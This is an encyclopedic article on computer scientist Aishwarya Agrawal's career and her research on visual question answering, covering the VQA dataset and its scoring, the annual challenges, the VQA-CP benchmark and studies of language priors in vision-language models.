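# Aishwarya Agrawal: career and research on visual question answering and vision-language models

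## Education, appointments and awards

Aishwarya Agrawal is a computer scientist who works on systems that combine images and language. She is an assistant professor at Université de Montréal, a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute, and a part-time research scientist at Google DeepMind. She is known mainly for her work on visual question answering (VQA). As a doctoral student, she helped create the 2015 dataset that drew many researchers to the task, and she then showed that models often answered its questions with little use of the images.

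In visual question answering (VQA), a computer receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language, and must answer the question. Someone might show it a photograph of a red plate and ask, "What color is the plate?" The program that answers is a vision-language model, which processes images and text together.

Such a model learns from training data, a large collection of images with questions and people's answers to them. Researchers then measure it on test data, which they keep out of the training. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so that different groups can compare their models on equal terms. However, a model can score well for the wrong reason. If most "What color is...?" questions in the training data have the answer "white", a model can learn to answer "white" from the wording alone, and it will be right fairly often. That pattern of likely answers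 is called a language prior. A model that relies on it will answer correctly when shown a white plate, so the mistake only becomes visible when the plate is another color, such as red.

### Doctoral training

Agrawal studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Gandhinagar, where she also took a minor in computer science, and graduated with a bachelor's degree in 2014. She received the institute's silver medal for academic performance, according to the biography NVIDIA published when it funded part of her doctorate. She went on to a PhD instead of taking a job. In an interview for AIhub's *From Visual Question Answering to multimodal learning* (2026), she said she made that choice out of curiosity, because she felt she did not yet know any field in depth. She had no settled plan then to become a professor or run a lab.

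Agrawal started at Virginia Tech but received her doctorate from Georgia Tech, in Atlanta, the only American university named in her later biographies. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues), the journal version of the paper that introduced the dataset, lists her affiliation as Virginia Tech, as do her conference papers from 2015 and 2016.

The change almost certainly happened because her adviser, Dhruv Batra, moved from Virginia Tech to Georgia Tech. Batra, who works on machine learning and computer vision, had led a research group at Virginia Tech since January 2013. His curriculum vitae, *Dhruv Batra*, dates the end of that post to August 2016 and the start of his Georgia Tech professorship to that autumn. Devi Parikh, the other senior researcher closest to Agrawal's doctoral work, also left Virginia Tech for Georgia Tech in August 2016, according to her *Curriculum Vitae*.

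Agrawal seems to have moved with them. Batra's Georgia Tech group, the MLP Lab, listed her as a PhD student from 2014, two years before the group arrived in Atlanta, so it evidently counted her time in Virginia as part of the same doctorate. Georgia Tech similarly said that her labmate Abhishek Das had worked with the two professors at Virginia Tech and continued with them in Atlanta. Agrawal therefore probably transferred in autumn 2016, give or take a term.

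Agrawal's senior co-authors on the main VQA papers were Batra, Parikh and C. Lawrence Zitnick, a computer vision researcher at Microsoft Research and later at Facebook. Zitnick and Margaret Mitchell, another author of the VQA paper, hosted Batra at Microsoft in the summer of 2015, when Parikh was a visiting researcher there. Agrawal shares first authorship of the paper's journal version with two other students, Jiasen Lu and Stanislaw Antol. Antol is listed first on the conference version, so researchers usually cite the dataset as "Antol et al." and readers can easily miss Agrawal's part in it.

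She also did three research internships. By her fourth year she had interned at Microsoft Research and at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Aniruddha Kembhavi, a researcher at the Allen Institute, was a co-author of her 2018 paper introducing VQA-CP, a re-split of the VQA data in which the common answers differ between training and test. The third internship, at DeepMind, came no later than November 2018, when it was listed in the biography for her Stanford seminar, *Visual Question Answering and Beyond* (Stanford NLP Group, 2018). She ended the talk with very recent work on agents that write programs to generate scenes from instructions. The agents learned by reinforced adversarial learning, which roughly means they improved by trial and error while a second network judged whether their output looked real.

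Agrawal led the organisation of the first VQA challenge and workshop, held in 2016 at CVPR, one of the main computer vision conferences, and co-organised the next two.

### The thesis and its committee

Agrawal defended her thesis, *Visual Question Answering and Beyond*, on 20 August 2019. Georgia Tech's *PhD Dissertation Defense by Aishwarya Agrawal* (2019) gives the committee as follows:

| Member | Post at the time | Role |
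|---|---|---|
| Dhruv Batra | School of Interactive Computing, Georgia Tech | Adviser |
| Devi Parikh | School of Interactive Computing, Georgia Tech | Committee member |
| James Hays | School of Interactive Computing, Georgia Tech | Committee member |
| C. Lawrence Zitnick | Research lead, Facebook AI Research, Menlo Park | Committee member |
| Oriol Vinyals | Research scientist, Google DeepMind, London | Committee member |

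In her own biographies, Agrawal usually says she "worked with" Batra and Parikh, without distinguishing between them. This is accurate, but Batra was her formal adviser, and he counts her among his PhD graduates. Parikh's long list of former students includes Lu and Antol but not Agrawal. So Parikh examined the thesis and co-wrote much of the research behind it, but did not formally supervise it.

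The thesis has three parts. The first covers how to build a large dataset of free-form questions and how to score the answers. The second presents methods for finding out how VQA models behave. Agrawal told AIhub that she became interested in this after other groups began building models on the dataset, because the models' average scores were similar and she wanted to know where each one was failing. In the third, she tried to make models rely less on language priors and more on the image, using a new evaluation protocol, a new model architecture and a new objective function (the quantity that a model's training tries to improve). The "beyond" in the title refers to future work. A household robot needs to do more than see and talk, so Agrawal closed by discussing how vision and language systems might learn to act.

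### DeepMind and Montréal

Agrawal was a full-time research scientist at DeepMind from August 2019, the month she defended her thesis, to December 2020. She has worked there one day a week since then, according to her Mila profile. She is also an assistant professor in the Department of Computer Science and Operations Research at the Université de Montréal.

Agrawal's professorship seems to have begun around the start of 2021. She worked full-time at DeepMind until the end of 2020, so an earlier start is unlikely, and the longest-standing doctoral student listed on the page of her Montréal group, the MAIR Lab, arrived in September 2021. The university had probably recruited her some time before she started, because she became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2020.

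The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) awards these chairs under the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, a federal programme. Each chair gives a researcher employed at a Canadian institution dedicated funding for their own research and for training students, over a five-year term that CIFAR can renew. The chairs are meant to attract AI researchers to Canada and keep them there. CIFAR's *Aishwarya Agrawal* dates the renewal of her chair to 2025.

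Since her doctorate, one of Agrawal's main collaborators has been Aida Nematzadeh, a research scientist at DeepMind. Two of their joint papers appeared in 2023. In one, they and their co-authors connected an existing vision model to an existing language model while training only a small number of new parameters. In the other, they measured how well vision-language models handle fine-grained detail. Yash Goyal, who was a doctoral student with Agrawal in Batra's group, co-wrote the first paper.

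### Fellowships and awards

NVIDIA's graduate fellowship supported Agrawal in 2018–2019. Google and Facebook then each awarded her a fellowship for 2019–2020, but she declined both because she was about to graduate. Most of her biographies still list them, marked as declined. *Visual Question Answering and Beyond* (2019), NYU's notice for a talk she gave that April, lists her as a finalist for Microsoft and Adobe research fellowships in 2017–2018 and for the Foley Scholars award in 2018. In 2018 she also took part in Rising Stars in EECS, a programme for early-career researchers in electrical engineering and computer science. Two major conferences, CVPR and NIPS (the machine learning meeting now called NeurIPS), gave her outstanding reviewer awards in 2017.

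Agrawal's PhD thesis won the College of Computing Dissertation Award and the Sigma Xi Best PhD Thesis Award at Georgia Tech in 2020. It was also one of two runners-up for the 2019 dissertation award of AAAI and ACM SIGAI, two professional bodies for AI researchers. Some biographies call this result an honourable mention.

IIT Gandhinagar gave Agrawal a Young Alumni Excellence Award in 2023 for academic achievement. Kaushik (2023), in *IIT Gandhinagar confers 4 alumni with Young Alumni Excellence Awards 2023*, reported that the institute honoured the other three recipients, all company founders, for entrepreneurship.

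Her most significant award is probably the 2025 Mark Everingham Prize, which she shares. The prize commemorates a computer vision researcher who helped to run one of the field's early benchmark competitions, and it rewards service to other researchers more than individual discovery. A dataset, open-source software or a well-run competition can qualify. The IEEE PAMI Technical Committee's *For Contributions to the Computer Vision Community* lists the judging criteria as the size of the benefit, the time and effort behind it, attention to the community's needs (particularly those of members whose needs others have overlooked), and how long the benefit lasts. Winners receive a modest 3,000 US dollars and a plaque. The prize's standing is clearer from its earlier winners, which include ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress in object recognition, and OpenCV, a very widely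 used software library.

The committee gave the 2025 prize to the series of VQA challenges for "stimulating a new strand of vision and language research". It named Agrawal, Goyal, Ayush Shrivastava (a former master's student of Parikh's), Batra, Parikh and "collaborators". The VQA project's website lists 31 other contributors, including Zitnick, Lu, Antol and Mitchell. A second 2025 prize went to the team behind SMPL, a family of models of the human body.

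Agrawal shared the 2025 Everingham Prize, a team award for building something that other people used. The committee's citation praised the whole series of VQA challenges, but Mila's *Aishwarya Agrawal awarded Everingham Prize 2025* (2025) applies its words to her personally and names only her in the headline, listing the other winners further down. She has a strong claim to be listed first, having led the first challenge and helped run the next two. Zitnick and Hays, who had both sat on her thesis committee, were among the winners of the same prize two years earlier for COCO, the collection of photographs from which the VQA team took its real-world images.

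## The VQA dataset and what early models did with it

### Why open-ended questions

In 2015, researchers mostly tested computer vision models by training them on a fixed set of labels, such as "dog" and "cat", and counting how often they picked the right one. Agrawal told AIhub that she and her co-authors were unhappy with this because such models can only learn the categories that someone has specified. She gave the example of a blind person who wants help from a machine and would have all sorts of questions to ask in ordinary language.

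Another option was captioning, in which a model writes a sentence describing an image. Agrawal and colleagues objected that a program could produce a reasonable caption from a rough idea of the scene and statistics about which words tend to go together, so a good caption was weak evidence of understanding. They also objected that captions were hard to score automatically. A question asks for something specific, often a background detail, and usually has an answer short enough for a program to check.

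Other groups had already built visual question answering datasets, but these were small and restricted. One had 1,449 images, and its answers were limited to 16 colors or 894 object categories. Another had 2,591 images and questions generated from templates. The VQA team wanted a far larger dataset in which people wrote both the questions and the answers freely.

### How the team collected the data

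The team, with Agrawal, Lu and Antol as equal first authors, started with 204,721 photographs from COCO, most of which show several objects in a natural setting. They added 50,000 clip-art scenes built from 20 jointed "paper doll" people, 31 animals and more than 100 objects. The clip art was for researchers who wanted to work on reasoning without first solving object recognition in messy photographs.

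Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then wrote the questions. The team worried about getting too many simple ones, such as "What color is the cat?" In pilot studies, they asked workers for questions that would be hard for a toddler, an alien or a smart robot, and the robot version produced the most interesting and varied questions. The final instructions described a robot that could already recognize objects, places, facial expressions, colors and textures. Workers had to "stump this smart robot" with a question that any human could easily answer while looking at the image.

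For each image, three workers wrote one question each. They could see the questions others had already asked about it, which discouraged repeats. This gave 614,163 questions about photographs and 150,000 about clip-art scenes.

Ten more workers answered each question while looking at the image. They had to give a brief phrase, without opinions or conversational language, and say whether they thought they had answered correctly. Another three people answered without seeing the image, and the team used their guesses as plausible wrong options in a multiple-choice version of the task. In total, the workers supplied about ten million answers.

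Most answers were very short, and 89% of those about photographs were a single word. About 38% of the questions about photographs had a yes/no answer, and 59% of those answers were "yes". "2" was the correct answer to about a quarter of the questions with a numerical answer. Models could learn many regularities like these as language priors.

### VQA accuracy

People often give different answers to the same question, so the team needed a score that allowed for disagreement. VQA accuracy gives an answer full credit if at least three annotators gave it, and partial credit if fewer did:

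accuracy = min(number of humans who gave that answer / 3, 1)

An annotator's answer can only be compared with those of the other nine annotators. To score machines the same way, the team compares a machine's answer with those from every possible set of nine annotators and averages the ten scores.

Suppose ten people say what color a plate is. Four say "red", three say "maroon", two say "burgundy" and one says "brown". If a model answers "burgundy", it scores 1/3 in the two sets of nine answers that leave out a "burgundy" and 2/3 in the other eight, for an average of 0.6. "Maroon" scores 2/3 in three sets and 1 in the other seven, for an average of 0.9. "Red" scores 1 in every set, because at least three matches remain whichever annotator is left out.

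Before comparing answers, the scoring program puts them in lower case, turns number words into digits and removes punctuation and articles. The answers must then match exactly, so a reasonable synonym can score zero. The team rejected looser measures of word similarity because they often group "left" with "right".

This is partly why humans reached only 83.30% on the photographs. They scored 95.77% on yes/no questions but 72.67% on questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number, where a correct answer can be worded in more ways. Their score fell to 40.81% when they saw only the question. On a smaller sample, people given a caption instead of the image scored 57.47%, which supports the team's view that captions leave out much of what the questions ask about.

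### The baseline network

The best model in the VQA paper had separate channels for the image and the question. An existing image-recognition network, VGGNet, turned the image into a list of 4,096 numbers. A second network, an LSTM, processed the question word by word and produced its own list. The model converted each list to 1,024 numbers and multiplied the two lists entry by entry. A final classifier used the result to choose among the 1,000 most common answers in the data. In their survey *Visual Question Answering*, Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) describe the same basic sequence in later systems, which extract features from both inputs, fuse them, and then produce an answer.

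The task was open-ended, but the model chose from 1,000 answers, which covered about 83% of the answers in the training and validation data. It scored 58.16% on test-standard, the part of the test data that researchers use for published comparisons. That was about 25 points below humans.

The team also tried versions that lacked one of the inputs. These are the scores on test-dev, the part of the test data meant for development, in percent:

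| Method | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "yes" | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Image only | 28.13 | 64.01 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| Question only | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
| Question and image | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |

The question-only model reached 50.39%. Adding the image raised this by just over seven points, so the wording of the questions was enough to get most of the full model's score. The question-only model had evidently learned strong language priors, and it even beat the people who answered without the image by almost ten points. They had only common sense to go on, while the model had been trained on hundreds of thousands of questions and answers from the same dataset.

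Still, the image helped with some questions. In a simpler model that represented each question by the words it contained, adding the image raised accuracy on "What sport...?" questions from about 38% to 81%, but lowered it slightly on "How many...?" questions, from about 44% to 40%. The image features seem to have conveyed the general scene, which is enough to recognize a tennis match but not to count the players.

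The paper also estimated that the best model performed as well as a child aged 4.74. I wouldn't take this seriously.

The team asked workers how old someone would need to be to answer each question, then weighted those ages by the model's accuracy. The average required age was 8.98, and the model was right a little over half the time, which gives an age close to 4.74. By the same calculation, a perfect model would have scored only 8.98.

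### The 2016 behaviour study

By mid-2016 most VQA models scored between 60% and 70%, and only five points separated the top nine entries in that year's challenge. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, tested three models on the validation data:

- the baseline network from the VQA paper, which scored 54.13%
- a model with attention, which gives more weight to the relevant parts of the image and question (57.02%)
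- MCB, the winner of the 2016 challenge, which also used attention (60.36%).

They first tested whether the models failed on unfamiliar material. For each test item, they found the training items that the model represented most similarly and measured their distance from it. Accuracy tended to fall as this distance grew, with a correlation of −0.41 for the baseline and −0.42 for the attention model. For MCB, the correlation was only −0.14, which was not significant. These figures probably overstate the relationship a little, because the researchers used whichever number of similar training items gave each model the strongest correlation.

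Unfamiliar answers were a bigger problem. The more the correct answer differed from the answers to similar training items, the worse all three models did, with correlations of −0.62 for the first two and −0.47 for MCB. In one example, the baseline failed on a question about green safety cones. The closest training questions were also about the color of cones, but those cones were orange. The model had been trained on many images of green things and many of cones, but it could not combine the two.

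In the second test, the researchers gave the models the opening words of each question and added more until it was complete. The baseline had settled on its final answer after half the question in 40% of cases, compared with 49% for the attention model and 45% for MCB. With half the question, the baseline reached about two-thirds of its full accuracy. Settling early can be reasonable, since the first few words often reveal what kind of answer to expect, but a model that ignores the rest will err when later words change the answer.

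For the third test, they kept the question the same and changed the image. They took 263 questions that each appeared with at least 25 images, and counted how often a model gave the same answer. For 56% of these questions, the baseline gave the same answer for at least half the images. The attention model did so for 42% and MCB for 40%, so the newer models responded more to the image.

However, repeating an answer was often a good strategy. Workers wrote their questions while looking at the images, and tended to ask "What covers the ground?" only when there was snow. A model could answer "snow" every time and be right. On questions where the baseline repeated one answer for just over half the images, it averaged 56% accuracy, slightly above its overall score. For MCB the figure was 73%, well above its overall 60%.

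Agrawal, Batra and Parikh called the models "myopic" and "stubborn", but said these words were only teaching aids, not claims that the models were like people. They also called the behavior "in some sense 'correct'", given how the models worked and what data they had. Training rewards a model for capturing the statistics of its dataset, and these models had done that. They asked whether the field needed new kinds of model or data with different biases. Agrawal's later work on both included VQA-CP.

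### The annual challenges

The first VQA challenge took place in 2016, and the sixth in 2021. Teams submitted their models' answers to a server, which scored them against a private answer key. The organizers divided the test data into four parts: one for development, one for published comparisons, one for choosing the winner, and a reserve whose results they never released. A model that did much worse on the reserve was probably fitted too closely to the public tests.

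Agrawal had a visible role in the VQA challenges throughout. The programme for VQA's June 2016 workshop in Las Vegas lists her as presenting the overview, the winners and the analysis of results. In 2018 she prepared the results presentation with Yash Goyal. By 2021 she was in Montréal, but she was still an organizer and gave the welcome and closing remarks, according to VQA's *Visual Question Answering Workshop* (2021). The Everingham Prize later recognized the challenge series.

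The 2016 winners, Fukui, Park and colleagues, scored 66.5% on test-standard with the method in *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding*, against 58.2% for the VQA team's own model. The VQA team's model multiplied each number representing the image by one number representing the question. Multimodal compact bilinear pooling (MCB) approximated multiplying every image number by every question number, which lets the two inputs interact in many more ways. Doing this in full would have required 12.5 billion learned parameters, so Fukui, Park and colleagues used a random projection to compress the result to 16,000 numbers.

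The new fusion method accounted for only part of the gain. In a controlled comparison on test-dev, it raised accuracy from 58.57% to 59.83%, and adding attention brought that to 62.50%. The winning entry also combined seven models, some of them trained on extra data.

From 2017, the challenge used a second version of the dataset, VQA v2.0, with about 1.1 million questions. It pairs similar images that have different answers to the same question. For "Who is wearing glasses?", one image might show a man wearing them and the other a woman. A model that relies only on the question's wording must get at least one answer in each pair wrong.

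Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but the organizers also plotted the 2015 and 2016 models on v2.0. Batra, Parikh and colleagues (2018) reported gains of 6.7 points for the 2017 winner and 3.4 points for the 2018 winner. Goyal and Agrawal gave the gain from the 2015 model to the 2016 winner as 7.0 points, and the 2018 winner's score as 72.41%. Working backwards gives the approximate figures in the first three rows:

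| Model | Accuracy on VQA v2.0 |
|---|---|
| 2015 baseline | about 55.3% |
| 2016 winner (MCB) | about 62.3% |
| 2017 winner | about 69.0% |
| 2018 winner (FAIR-A*) | 72.41% |
| 2019 winner (MCAN) | 75.23% |
| 2020 winner (GridFeat+MoVie) | 76.29% |
| 2021 winner (AliceMind) | 79.34% |

The 2018 score comes from the part of the test data that decided the winner, and the later ones come from test-standard. This makes little difference, since the 2019 winner scored 75.23% and 75.26% on the two parts, according to its code repository, *mcan-vqa* (2019).

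Language priors remained a problem even as scores rose. In 2018, Goyal and Agrawal removed every question whose correct answer was the most common one for its type in the training data, and the teams' accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points. When Goyal and Agrawal also removed questions with the second most common answer, the total drop was 15 to 16 points. The second test probably exaggerates the problem, because it removes nearly all the yes/no questions, on which models score highest.

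Soon after the 2021 challenge, the same Alibaba group reached 81.26% on v2.0, just above the human score of 80.83%. Their system, described in *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2021), combined 46 general models with specialist modules for reading text and clocks. It beat humans by almost five points on the "other" questions, where people lose credit for unusual wording, but trailed them by nine points on questions with numerical answers. Zhang (2021), in the *South China Morning Post*, reported 81.26% as Alibaba's challenge result, but the winning entry scored 79.34%.

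These results support Agrawal's 2026 statement to AIhub that performance on the task had improved "by ~25% over the last 10 years", if she meant percentage points. On v2.0, the 2021 winner was about 24 points above the 2015 baseline, and Alibaba's later entry was about 26 points above it. The 2021 winner's relative improvement was around 43%. A relative gain of 25% would have taken the baseline to about 69%, which the winning team had already reached in 2017.

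## Testing whether models learn the task or the dataset

### Why an ordinary test split rewards guessing

Researchers make an ordinary test by setting aside a random part of a dataset. The test is in-distribution, meaning that the training and test data have the same statistics. Answers that are common in training are also common in the test, so a model can raise its score either by learning the language prior or by making better use of the image.

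In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) calculated how well guessing could score on the original VQA data. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". For questions beginning "Do you see a", a program that always answered "yes" would score 87%, because people mostly asked about things they could see.

Their remedy was VQA v2.0, the paired version that the challenge used from 2017. For each question, they showed a worker the 24 images most similar to the original and asked for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. For 22% of the questions, workers found no such image. Few photographs show bananas that aren't yellow, for example. Models trained on the old data did worse on the new pairs. MCB, the 2016 challenge winner, fell from 60.36% to 54.22%.

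A question-only model that Goyal and colleagues trained on the new data still reached 43.01% accuracy. Pairing had weakened the language priors, but the training and test data shared those that remained.

### VQA-CP

Agrawal tested models out of distribution by leaving the priors in the training data and changing them in the test data. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017, presented at CVPR 2018), Agrawal, Batra and colleagues did this without collecting new questions or images. They pooled the VQA training and validation data, whose answers were public, and split it again.

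They first grouped items with the same question type (the first few words) and the same answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go in one group if the answer to both is "white". "What color is the dog?" with the answer "black" goes in another. They then put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. If the "white" group is in training and the "red" group is in test, a model that always answers "white" to these questions will get the "red" ones wrong.

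It would be unfair to test a model on words it had never encountered, so the splitting procedure favored training groups that covered the words in the test groups. In the version built from VQA v2, the training questions contain 99% of the distinct words in the test questions, excluding words like "is" and "the". A model can still learn what red looks like from questions that open differently, such as "What color are the...?"

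These are the results on the v2 data, in percent:

| Model | Ordinary VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| Question only | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| Baseline network from the VQA paper | 51.61 | 19.73 |
| Neural Module Networks | 51.62 | 27.47 |
| Stacked Attention Networks (SAN) | 52.02 | 24.96 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 |

SAN, a widely used model that uses the question to pick out relevant parts of the image, lost more than half its accuracy. It had learned the usual answer to each kind of question, and in the test that answer was usually wrong. On yes/no questions it scored 38.35%, which is worse than random guessing. The two training sets were almost the same size, so a shortage of data can't explain the drop.

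VQA-CP deliberately makes the usual answers differ sharply between training and test. Outside a benchmark, the usual answers may vary between places or groups of users, but rarely by that much. A low score on VQA-CP is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would be wrong in use, though it is good evidence that the model relies on language priors.

### Two attempts at a remedy

In the same paper, Agrawal and colleagues proposed the Grounded VQA model (GVQA) to make guessing harder. The question "What color is the plate?" specifies both what to look at (the plate) and what kind of answer to give (a color). GVQA separates the two, because an ordinary model learns them together and can learn that plates are white.

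One part of GVQA receives the image and the question without its opening words, so "What color is the plate?" becomes "plate". It finds the relevant region of the image, checks that region for about 2,000 concepts, and might return "plate", "round" and "red". Another part receives the whole question but no image, and chooses one of 50 clusters of answers, in this case colors. GVQA then combines the two results and answers "red", the recognized concept that is also a color. For a yes/no question such as "Is the cone green?", GVQA instead extracts the word "green" and checks whether it has recognized green in the image.

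GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 24.96% for SAN, the model it was built on. On the ordinary VQA v2, it scored lower than SAN, 48.24% to 52.02%. Some loss was likely because language priors help on that test.

Almost all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 38.35% to 57.99%. On questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number, it rose by only 0.4 points. MCB, which had no protection against priors but used a stronger image network, beat GVQA overall. GVQA's clearer advantage may be that a person can inspect the recognized concepts and the chosen cluster to see which part went wrong.

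Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, kept existing models and changed how they trained them. They attached a small second network that receives only the model's internal representation of the question and tries to guess the answer. The main model learns to answer correctly while making that guess difficult. It minimizes

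L_VQA − λ_Q · L_QA − λ_H · L_H

Here L_VQA is the main model's error and L_QA is the question-only network's error. L_H measures how much less certain the question-only network is than the main model, so it rewards the model for becoming more certain of its answer once it has the image. The two λ values set the strength of each effect. If λ_Q is too high, the model loses even the information that a color question needs a color answer.

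This raised SAN's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 24.96% to 33.29%, two points above GVQA. On the ordinary VQA v2, accuracy fell by 0.1 points on the validation data but by 2.33 points on test-standard. With UpDn, a stronger model, the method raised the VQA-CP score by only 1.43 points. UpDn's accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 42.27% to 65.49%, but its accuracy on "other" questions fell from 46.05% to 35.48%.

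### How methods exploited the benchmark

By 2020, VQA-CP was the standard out-of-distribution test for visual question answering. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) argued that much of the progress on it was illusory, for three reasons.

1. Most methods exploited the way the benchmark was built. Answers that are common in training are rare in the test, and the reverse. If most training answers to a type of yes/no question are "yes", a model can do well by answering "no".
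2. VQA-CP has no validation set, so many researchers chose their models' settings using the test set.
3. To check that a method still worked on ordinary data, researchers usually retrained the model on VQA v2. That meant testing a different copy of the model, after training on balanced data where the trick has much less effect.

To demonstrate this, Teney and colleagues built some deliberately useless methods and held out 8,000 training items as an in-distribution test. One method used only the opening words of the question and not the image. It counted the training answers for that question type, then picked one at random, favoring rare ones. It scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, better than any published method in their comparison. It got almost nothing right on "other" questions, yet its overall score of 31.81% was slightly higher than GVQA's.

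Another method blocked an ordinary trained model from giving its top-ranked answer. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 42.98% to 82.44%, but overall accuracy on the 8,000 held-out items fell from 64.73% to 30.90%.

A third method was closer to the published ones. It trained a model to give the correct answer a low score whenever the question came with a random image. At its best setting, it reached 55.37% on VQA-CP, above the 52.01% of the best published method they listed. Its score fell by over ten points on the held-out items, but the drop appeared to be less than three points after the usual retraining on VQA v2.

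Teney and colleagues recommended testing the same trained model on both kinds of data and concentrating on "other" questions, which are much harder to answer correctly with a trick. On these questions, Agrawal's two remedies look weak. GVQA gained 0.4 points over SAN, while the adversarial method gained 4.3 points with SAN but lost 10.6 with UpDn. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had acknowledged that they had no validation set, and they reported the best settings they found.

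The first objection also applies to GVQA's removal of each question's opening words, because those words define the VQA-CP groups. But the removal wasn't the only source of GVQA's improvement, since a version that kept the whole question still beat SAN by almost seven points on the v1 data.

The critique means that a higher score on VQA-CP is weak evidence of better visual grounding. It doesn't affect the original finding, since SAN, MCB and the baseline network weren't designed for VQA-CP and all lost more than 20 points on it.

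### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Agrawal took up this criticism in her next large study, *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (Agrawal, Kajić et al., 2022), with Aida Nematzadeh and other DeepMind colleagues. They cited the point that methods can exploit a known difference between training and test data. They instead trained models on one existing dataset and tested them on others, which differed in many unplanned ways.

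They used two models, ViLBERT and ALBEF, that can learn from millions of captioned images before training on a VQA dataset. Each had one version that chose from a fixed list of answers and another that wrote its own. They ran each version across the datasets, with and without the captioned images, for a total of 128 experiments.

The main comparison used four datasets. Besides VQA v2, there was GQA, whose template-generated questions often need several steps of reasoning, and Visual Genome, whose questions concern either a whole image or one region. The fourth was VizWiz, which consists of photographs and spoken questions from visually impaired people. These are the scores for the version of ALBEF that wrote its own answers, in percent, with the in-distribution results in bold:

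| Test data | Trained on VQA v2 | Trained on GQA | Trained on Visual Genome | Trained on VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | **72.09** | 50.33 | 33.39 | 34.44 |
| GQA | 50.10 | **64.24** | 23.64 | 22.80 |
| Visual Genome | 39.20 | 22.79 | **44.55** | 9.13 |
| VizWiz | 19.81 | 12.50 | 12.25 | **47.14** |

The smallest drop in the main comparison was 5.3 points, on Visual Genome, when the model had trained on VQA v2. VizWiz, the only one of the four datasets that came from people who needed the answers, was the hardest to transfer to. Even the best score from training on another dataset was 27 points lower than the score from training on VizWiz itself. Part of that gap is probably due to the 28% of VizWiz questions that have no answer, often because the photograph is blurred or misses the object. Training on the other datasets does little to teach a model to answer "unanswerable".

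Fixed answer lists were another cause. A model limited to the common answers in VQA v2 could score at most 43.6% on VizWiz. But models scored at least 21.5 points below such maximums, and a clear gap remained when Agrawal and colleagues counted only questions whose answers appeared in both datasets' lists.

They then examined individual failures. Some came from language priors. A model trained on Visual Genome answered "helmet" when asked what a skateboarder was wearing to protect his head, although his head was bare. Other failures came from unfamiliar wording. When the answer is "dog", GQA usually asks "What animal...?", while Visual Genome has questions like "Who is holding the Frisbee?" A model trained on GQA was 47 points less accurate on questions with that answer in Visual Genome than in GQA.

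The study also found that ViLBERT and ALBEF scored 22 to 26 points lower on VQA-CP than on VQA v2, about the same drop as MCB had shown years earlier. CF-VQA, an older kind of model with a specific correction for language bias, dropped only about ten points. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that such a correction helped more than newer architectures or more pretraining data. Given the 2020 critique, a small drop on VQA-CP isn't enough to establish that conclusion.

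Some of the measured failures came from the scoring method. VQA accuracy requires an exact match, so a model loses credit for "table" when the expected answer is "on table". Models trained on the same dataset can learn its preferred wording, which gives them an advantage over models trained on other data. The researchers therefore asked people to judge ViLBERT's answers, and counted an answer as correct if at least four of five judges accepted it. Scores rose by up to 33.5 points, usually more for the version that generated its own answers. Human judging narrowed the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution results but did not eliminate it.

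Human judgment was not a perfect standard either, because the judges split three to two on 32% of the questions. The study measured the effect of different answers across datasets, but not of different questions or images. It covered only two models, trained on at most 15 million captions, and Agrawal and colleagues left open whether training on billions would help.

### Language priors in newer models

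Two studies from 2026 tested much newer models, with mixed results. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write new questions about 540 images from existing benchmarks. For the hardest set, Gemini received only the image, so it couldn't reuse wording from an existing question. All eleven models tested did worse on these than on the original questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 64.6% to 31.6%, and GPT-5 mini from 61.1% to 33.3%.

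Singla and colleagues attribute the drop to reliance on the text, but their own control makes this doubtful. When they ran six smaller open models without the images, accuracy fell to between 1% and 9%, and it was only 5% to 9% even on the original questions. By comparison, the question-only model of 2015 scored 50% on VQA. Since the six models could answer so few questions from the text alone, the new questions may instead be harder. Human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers that Gemini wrote for the hardest set, which also suggests that those questions are difficult.

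*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) found more direct evidence of guessing. The researchers tested open models, mainly on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in an image. Without any image, the models scored close to chance, so they weren't answering from the question alone. But when the researchers deleted three-quarters of the image data passed to the language model, two of the models lost only about three points, and two others showed no steady decline.

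The researchers then edited images to replace the object being asked about with something unrelated. The correct answer was now "no", but models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases, seemingly because of the rest of the scene. For example, a model may report a glove in a photograph of a baseball game even when there isn't one.

So these models use the image more than the early VQA models did, but they also fill in details based on what usually appears together. Lan and colleagues tested only open models, and companies have released stronger systems since both studies, so neither study establishes how common the problem is in the best current models.

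### Scoring answers with a language model

Singla and colleagues used a language model to mark the answers, which avoids the problem of exact matching. Agrawal's group in Montréal had tested this approach for visual question answering three years earlier, in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2023). They called their method LAVE, for LLM-Assisted VQA Evaluation.

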